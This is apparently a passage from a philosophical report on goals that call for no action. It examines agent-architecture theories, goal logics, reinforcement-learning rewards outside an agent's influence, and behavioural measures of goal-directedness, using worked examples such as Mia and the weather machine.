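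This improves on a bare list of properties because it explains why a goal has the status it has. Hannah's goal stops because she believes that Ivan will send the report. The student's wish about pi stops once he understands the proof, because he then believes that what he wishes for is impossible. The two goals fail different tests and would restart under different conditions. If Ivan's upload fails, Hannah's goal can resume at once, but no comparable event could restart the student's.

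Castelfranchi and Paglieri's stages suggest that an agent examines each goal before committing to it. Beaudoin and Sloman do not require this. In their design, assessment can come before or after a goal becomes an intention, and a sufficiently insistent goal can reach the planner without any assessment. If a nanny reports a baby at the edge of a ditch, the nursemaid may send a command first and consider its drawbacks later. Because of their filter, an agent may also never examine some of its goals. Castelfranchi and Paglieri's account therefore works best for goals that get the agent's attention and leave it time to think.

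In *Motivation and Agency* (2003), the philosopher Alfred Mele discusses *motivation-encompassing attitudes*, which by their nature include motivation to act. Wanting to shut the door and intending to shut it are plausible examples, since it is hard to see how Anna could want to shut the door without being at all motivated to shut it. By contrast, when Lena wants her club to win, she has no action of her own in mind, so she need not be motivated to do anything in particular.

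Mele's category is therefore narrower than this report's category of motivational attitudes. It would suit someone who thinks goals must involve motivation to act but not necessarily a decision. On that view, a man who is strongly tempted to ring his former wife but has decided not to would have a goal of ringing her, while Lena would have no goal during the match. The distinction is useful even to those who prefer the wide concept, because it shows that "motivational" can mean either that an attitude includes motivation to do something or that it is a way of being for or against a state.

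### Preferences that are not goals

The wide concept may seem to count far too many preferences as goals. People prefer one thing to another all day, and it would be absurd to say that someone who slightly prefers the blue mug has a goal about mugs.

Many preferences compare states rather than being attitudes toward a single one, and the Birmingham theory treats these separately. Sloman's motivators include motive *generators*, which produce motives, and motive *comparators*, which help to choose between them. A comparator could lead Lena to prefer a narrow defeat to a heavy one without generating a goal of losing narrowly. The same applies to the preference between mugs, if the question only comes up when someone offers a choice.

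The definition also counts mild attitudes toward single states as goals. A man notices that his neighbour is painting a fence, thinks that green would be nice, and soon forgets about it. By the definition, he had a goal that the fence be green, with very little importance or insistence and no commitment. That sounds odd, but it causes no problem in a theory that can represent how small the goal was. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, accepts that an agent that generates its own goals may have an unlimited number of them. He limits how many can hold the agent's *planning attention* at once, because each one uses resources, and too many would leave the agent little time for anything but bookkeeping.

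So the wide concept counts some trivial things as goals, though not every preference. Requiring a minimum of importance or insistence could exclude the trivial ones, but the minimum would be arbitrary. It also would not bring back the narrow concept, because it would not depend on whether the agent acts.

### Whether "motivational" brings action back in

A more serious worry is that the definition removes action from one clause but restores it in another. Sloman described motivators as mechanisms and representations that "tend to produce or modify or select between actions", given the agent's beliefs. Beaudoin and colleagues say that motives tend to influence behaviour, and "make true" sounds like an instruction to act. If a motivational attitude has to lead toward action, Lena and the Weather Watchers may have no goals.

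Part of the answer is that an attitude can influence what someone does without helping to bring its state about, so requiring only that it influence action is much weaker than the action requirement. For example, Hannah keeps refreshing her inbox and Lena cancels dinner to watch the match because each has a goal, but they aren't doing these things to attain it.

This covers nearly all human cases, but the Weather Watchers don't behave at all. To include them, we need the broader definition of a motivational attitude, as one that can influence thought, feeling *or* action. Beaudoin and colleagues' wording about motives doesn't quite allow this, because it specifically mentions behaviour. Their account of motivators is somewhat more useful here, because it includes a tendency to distract executive processes, which is an effect on thought. A Watcher that could not stop thinking about rain would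 have that tendency.

The Watcher has a goal it cannot pursue, even if deliberating counts as a kind of action. Beaudoin and Sloman do speak of internal as well as external activity, so one could say that the Watcher acts when it wonders whether the clouds will reach it, but wondering does not make it rain.

The phrase "make true" could also be replaced with "to be true", which describes an agent's being in favour of a state equally well without suggesting who should bring it about. Beaudoin and colleagues were describing autonomous agents, which they take to be capable of pursuing their motives in a world they cannot fully control, so their labels naturally suit goals that such an agent can do something about. But an agent that can generally pursue its motives may still be unable to pursue some of them.

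### Dispositions that nothing triggers

A critic can object that if a disposition to attend, feel or act is never triggered, calling it a goal does not explain anything that happened. The explanation would be as empty as that of the medical student in a Molière play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Most of the goals that the narrow concept excludes do have effects, even though they don't bring about the state. Hannah watches the clock, Lena groans at the equaliser, and the mother is short with her son. The complaint applies only to goals with no effects at all, such as the goal of the hungry agent that is still under attack.

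In that agent, the goal of approaching the energy source is an internal state, not just a label for what the agent would do. The sight of the source generated a motive, a process gave the motive a level of insistence, and the filter blocked it because that level was below the threshold. This explains why the agent ignores the source during the attack and lets us predict that it will turn toward the source afterward if the motive is still active. The motive also distinguishes this agent from one that was never hungry but behaves in exactly the same way during the attack.

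The same design clarifies the distinction, mentioned in discussing the Weather Watchers, between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one. The nursemaid has a standing concern for each baby, which would generate a goal of recharging Ba if the nursemaid noticed Ba's low charge. Until then, it has the concern but not the goal. Once a nanny's report has led it to form the goal, it has that goal even if it then postpones it. So we need not credit people with every goal their concerns could generate.

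But this answer depends on the mechanism, which we can inspect only in a program. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* explicitly makes no claim that its architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind, and presents the design as an early stage in a search for a better one. If people do not have separate goals, generators and filters, the distinction between a blocked goal and a goal that does not exist yet may not clearly apply to them. *Perturbance*, a set of slides by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka, also raises the problem of motivator identity, which presumably includes when motivators at two different times are the same motivator. The claim that Lena had *one* goal from childhood until August depends on how that problem is solved.

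The objection about unnoticed goals is the strongest of the three, because no choice of words can show that such a goal exists in somebody's mind. We can answer the objection about preferences by saying how important or insistent a goal is, and the objection about action by choosing a suitable definition of "motivational".

The filter makes matters worse, because it can be used to explain away any case where a goal fails to appear. Suppose that on the night the guard forgets to lock the cells, Felix notices that the usual click is missing and a third prisoner, Karl, does not. Karl may not want to be free, or he may want it as much as Felix does but be too absorbed in a letter from home to notice anything else. Both explanations fit what happened, so a psychologist would need to measure Karl's threshold separately, perhaps by checking whether he also misses other things that he is known to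 care about. If he looks up at once when someone mentions his daughter but never reacts to the locks, his absorption in the letter is a poor explanation.

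## How formal models treat goals that call for no action

We can only guess from Karl's behaviour whether he wants to be free. In a formal model, the designer writes down what the agent wants, so we can check how the model treats a want that the agent can do nothing about. Some models are logics, in which a goal is a statement that the agent wants to be true. Others use rewards, which are numbers that measure how well things are going for the agent.

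### Goals, persistent goals and intentions

Cohen and Levesque present one of the most influential logics in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They wanted principles for designing artificial agents that would also approximate a theory of human action. Their logic takes belief and goal as basic and defines intention in terms of them. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) restate the main definitions slightly differently and extend them to teams.

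An agent's goal can be any statement, including one about what other people do, as long as it is consistent with the agent's beliefs and other goals. Lena can have the goal that her football club stay up, because she thinks the result is still open, and the woman who wants sunshine in a thousand years can have hers. The music lover can't have the goal that Mozart lived into his late seventies, because he believes Mozart didn't. The student who understands the proof about pi can't have his goal either. The logic therefore excludes goals that an agent believes are ruled out, but allows goals that the agent believes are beyond its control.

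A *persistent goal* is more demanding. An agent has a persistent goal that *p*, for a reason *q*, if:

1. it believes that *p* is false now;
2. it has the goal ◇*p*, that *p* be true at some time;
3. it keeps this goal until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

Levesque and colleagues describe such an agent as committed to achieving *p*, yet none of the three conditions involves any action by the agent. Lena meets all three on the last day of the season. Her commitment is to keep wanting something, and a supporter who simply got bored at half-time would lack that commitment.

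The first condition excludes maintenance goals. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) describes a persistent goal as a sort of achievement goal. Once the office door is shut, Anna can't have a persistent goal that it be shut. She can have the ordinary goal that it stay shut (□*p*), or a persistent goal of having finished a recording with the door shut throughout.

Only *intention* involves the agent's own action. Agents intend an action when they have a persistent goal of having done it themselves while believing throughout that they were doing it. Levesque and colleagues show how an intention can develop from a goal in stages, which we can apply to Hannah and the quarterly report.

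| What Hannah has as a persistent goal | Her reason for keeping it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The client has the report | None needed | Nobody in particular |
| The report has been sent | She wants the client to have it | Anyone |
| She has sent the report | She wants it to have been sent | Hannah |
| She has sent it knowingly, which is her intention | She wants to have sent it | Hannah |

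If Hannah discovers that the report has already gone, she can drop the last three goals. The definitions work less well while Ivan is still uploading it. She still wants the report to have been sent, so she still has her reason for the third goal. She also doesn't believe that she has sent it or that she never will, so the third condition requires her to keep intending to send it herself. A designer could prevent this by adding to her reason the condition that nobody else is sending it, which would have much the same effect as the dependence belief that Lorini and colleagues include in intention.

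A team member can have a persistent goal while somebody else does the work. Levesque and colleagues prove that if two agents are jointly committed to *p*, each has a persistent goal that *p*. They also prove that an agent who privately discovers that *p* has come about must try to make this known to both. So if Hannah and Ivan had agreed to get the report to the client, Ivan would still have to tell Hannah once the upload finished.

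Persistent goals don't require effort, so theorists have to be careful about what they infer from them. Cohen and Levesque proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's persistent goals eventually come about. According to Creel, Munindar Singh objected that the conditions were inadequate and that the theorem seemed to imply that goals come about even if the agent never tries to achieve them. Lena's wanting a club to stay in the top division does not keep it there, though it may be reasonable to expect success from a competent agent that works for what it wants.

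### Effort and acceptable outcomes

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues consider both a wide and a narrow definition of a goal in one paper. The wide definition is a mental attitude representing preferred progressions of a system of agents, where a progression is a course that events might take. This allows goals about other agents, such as that somebody else come to believe something. The narrow definition adds that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about" these progressions, because an agent with a goal will typically do more than hope.

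A definition has to cover all goals, but one qualified by "typically" describes only most of them. Their other reason is that a goal should differ from a specification of how a program ought to behave, which nobody has to be pursuing. But the first definition already makes this distinction by calling a goal a mental attitude, since a specification in a programmer's manual is not one of the program's attitudes.

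The effort clause also appears to contradict the idea of a suspended goal, which an agent has adopted but is not pursuing. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues notice this and reply that a suspended goal becomes active as soon as this is possible and needed. Hannah's goal fits that description while Ivan is sending the report, so the effort clause requires little more of her than the backup reading of "requires" did.

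Their list of goal types includes the *query goal*, which is a goal of finding out whether something is true. Using the narrow concept, one could also say that after Ivan calls through the wall, Hannah's only remaining goal is to know whether the client has the report, and that she pursues it by checking her inbox. But this cannot explain why learning that the upload had succeeded would relieve her and learning that it had failed would alarm her, since either answer would satisfy the goal equally well.

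Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, start from outcomes instead of effort. An outcome is something that an agent expects to achieve or that "can possibly occur". An agent ranks alternative outcomes, and its desires, goals and intentions all come from these rankings:

- A *desire* is any acceptable outcome.
- A *goal* is the preferred outcome in a ranking.
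- An *intention* is an acceptable outcome that does not conflict with the agent's beliefs.

In an example from Governatori and colleagues, Alice would most like to spend Saturday visiting John, and her second choice is to visit her parents. She knows John is away, so she intends to visit her parents, but visiting John is still her desire and her goal. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, she could not keep the goal of visiting John that day, because it conflicts with what she believes. Governatori and colleagues require only intentions to be consistent with beliefs, so in their model an agent can have goals it knows it can't achieve.

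However, the framework's definition of intention seems too wide. If staying up is Lena's preferred outcome and she does not believe it is impossible, the definition allows her to *intend* that her club stay up. In one of the framework's abstract cases, an agent forms an intention about something it already knows to be true, because it is then certain to succeed. The framework was built to help agents choose what to work on, and a further condition about the agent's influence would suit that purpose. Adding this condition to the definition of intention would leave the definition of a goal as wide as before.

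### Rewards that no action affects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in each situation, and its value is the total reward it is expected to bring. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that part of an agent's situation, *e*, is something that no action affects, such as the weather. Let *s* be the rest of the situation and *a* the action. Suppose also that the reward is a sum, *r*₁(*s*, *e*, *a*) + *r*₂(*e*), whose second part depends only on *e*, like the term *u*(*c*) in Rolf and Asada's formula. The value of a policy *π* is then

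*V*(*π*) = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*₁(*s*ₜ, *e*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] + E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*₂(*e*ₜ)]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Since no action affects *e*, each possible history of the weather is equally likely under every policy. The second term is therefore the same number, *C*, whatever the agent does. When we compare two policies, *C* cancels:

*V*(*π*) − *V*(*π*′) = E under *π* [Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*₁] − E under *π*′ [Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*₁]

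So *r*₂ raises or lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The value the agent places on the weather for its own sake therefore does not affect the agent's choices. The weather may still affect them through *r*₁, for instance if walking is less pleasant in the rain.

An agent called Mia values a walk at 1, staying at home at 0, and sunshine at 10 wherever she is. The chance of sun is 0.5, so walking scores 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 and staying scores 5. If she valued sunshine at 1,000, the scores would be 501 and 500, and she would still walk.

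*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves a more general form of this result, that the best policy for the part of the reward that actions can affect is also a best policy for the whole reward. ("Exogenous" means outside the agent's influence.) The paper's example is a mobile phone network that adjusts its settings to reduce the number of customers with a slow connection. That number also depends on how many people are using their phones and on the state of the atmosphere, neither of which the settings change.

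Dietterich and colleagues want to remove exogenous rewards because these rewards slow down learning. Suppose Mia doesn't know what walking is worth and has to estimate it from experience. Her reward for a walk is 11 on a sunny day and 1 on a dull one, which gives a variance of 25. By a simple bound that Dietterich and colleagues use, 25 / (0.1 × 0.5²) = 1,000 days of walking are enough to make her at least 90 per cent sure of being within half a point of the true average. Without the reward for sunshine, every walk brings exactly 1, and a single day is enough. The reward for sunshine only adds noise here, but removing an exogenous reward can slow down learning if that reward tends to cancel out variation in the other rewards.

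This supports Rolf and Asada's decision to exclude sunshine from a robot's goals, since a learner that ignores it will do better as long as its options stay the same. But suppose Mia can buy a machine that raises the chance of sun to 0.9 and takes 2 off her score when it runs. Walking with the machine scores 1 + 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 8, and walking without it still scores 6, so she switches it on. Sunshine is worth 10 to her, as before, but that value now changes what she does. If an engineer had deleted it to speed up her learning, she would leave the machine off.

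This kind of model leaves out part of what an interest goal does. Suppose that, before anyone sells the machine, Mia can give up 0.1 of her score for a perfect weather forecast. She will walk whatever it predicts, so getting the forecast would only lower her score from 6 to 5.9, and she should decline it. Lena, however, gives up a dinner to watch a match that she can't affect. To reproduce her choice, we would have to add a separate reward for watching or for knowing the match score, and the model would not explain why someone who wants her club to win should also have that reward.

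The forecast becomes useful if Mia has a machine that brings sun on four out of five days that would otherwise be dull. With the forecast, she can run the machine only on those otherwise dull days, which halves the average cost and raises her score from 8 to 9, so the forecast is worth up to 1 point to her. The model therefore explains well why the prisoner listens for unlocked doors, since his attention might one day help him, but it explains the supporter's attention poorly.

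### Preferences over policies as the meaning of goals

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They suggest that reward functions get their meaning from preferences over policies, so two functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies the same way. They also compare rewards to utilities in decision theory, where adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the preferences.

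Let Noah be an agent who enjoys walking as much as Mia does but doesn't care about the sun.

| Policy | Mia (sun is worth 10) | Noah (sun is worth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, no machine | 6 | 1 |
| Stay, no machine | 5 | 0 |
| Walk, with machine | 8 | −1 |
| Stay, with machine | 7 | −2 |

Before the machine exists, only the options in the first two rows are available. In those rows, each of Mia's rewards is 5 higher than Noah's, so on Abel and Ho's suggestion their reward functions mean the same thing. Once all four options are available, the reward functions mean different things, because Mia ranks walking with the machine first and Noah ranks it third. On this suggestion, Mia's interest goal of sunshine has no meaning until her options change.

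This result is awkward because neither agent changed when the machine went on sale. A defender of the suggestion could say that the meaning of Mia's rewards depends on how she would rank policies in every environment, including those with weather machines, so that her rewards would have differed in meaning from Noah's all along. But then we again have to decide which imaginary powers to allow, a problem that also arose when Smith and Milligan discussed the Weather Watchers. If we allow every imaginary power, even a reward for sunshine in a thousand years has a meaning, and meaning then has very little to do with what an agent can actually do.

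It seems better to say that rewards express preferences over *outcomes*. Mia prefers a 0.9 chance of sun to a 0.5 chance, whether or not she can choose between them, and Noah is indifferent. Abel and Ho's own discussion offers some support for this. They describe work by Bowling and colleagues (2023) on when a reward function can represent an agent's preferences. In that work, preferring one policy to another means preferring, in the long run, the outcomes it produces. If preferences over policies depend on preferences over outcomes, we can ask directly which outcomes an agent prefers, including among those that every available policy makes equally likely.

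Abel and Ho expect the question of what goals represent to have many reasonable answers. Preferences over policies are a sensible answer for someone designing a reward to get a certain behaviour, because two rewards that always produce the same behaviour are interchangeable for that purpose. This answer is worse for someone who wants to know what an agent cares about.

### Measuring goal-directedness

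If goals that call for no action leave no trace in the ranking of policies, we should expect measures based on behaviour to miss them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how far a system's behaviour looks like an attempt to maximise a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each level of success that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
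2. See which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of pure guessing from the accuracy of that prediction.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and one that picks a side at random scores 0.

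MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for a utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. If no action affects the outcome, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is pure guessing. The score subtracts the accuracy of guessing from that policy's accuracy, which leaves 0. Before the machine goes on sale, Mia therefore scores 0 for wanting sunshine. Afterwards she always switches it on and scores 0.69 for that choice.

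They sum up the proof by saying that a system can never be goal-directed toward a utility function it cannot affect. This is reasonable if "goal-directed" means that the system's behaviour is directed at a result. But they also say that the measure shows how much *evidence* a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that more cautious reading, we can conclude from Mia's first score only that her walks provide no evidence of what she thinks of the weather.

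The measure also doesn't distinguish between pursuing an outcome and avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a policy of getting as little cheese as possible predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance could fix this. Without that change, Anna, who always shuts the office door, and Ben, who always opens it, would get the same score for the goal of having the door shut.

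In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that such measures confuse being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. They change the mouse example in three ways. In the first, there is no cheese, so a mouse looking for some behaves no better than one that wanders. In the second, a stone that craves cheese replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

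They conclude from the first case that the definition, as it stands, makes any agent "goal-directed toward anything outside of its influence". They argue that 0 is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is a strange reading, because 0 is also the lowest possible score and the score for acting at random. They are less sure how the measure treats the black hole, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states on the way. The proof about outcomes that a system cannot affect may not apply, but the score is still 0 if every route has the same utility.

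Their general complaint is stronger than these details. The stone has only one option, so it scores 0 for every utility function, and so would a Weather Watcher that had been hoping for rain all month. Since both get the same score, we can't use the measure to determine whether a system has an interest goal. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to first estimate what a system is capable of, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do. This should help with a clumsy mouse that is trying hard, but it is less likely to help with the Watcher, which has no options and so is already doing the best it can by doing nothing.

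One could also change a system's options and see what it does. But if it buys a weather machine on the first morning that shops sell them, we still have to ask whether the goal is old or new, as with Felix's unlocked door. We know the answer for Mia because we wrote her reward function. For a trained neural network, MacDermott and colleagues think that examining its internal workings could have advantages over observing its behaviour, although the methods are still at an early stage. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this would identify the goal, because researchers would still have to distinguish between one goal and a slightly more specific one, such as wanting sunshine and wanting sunshine at weekends.
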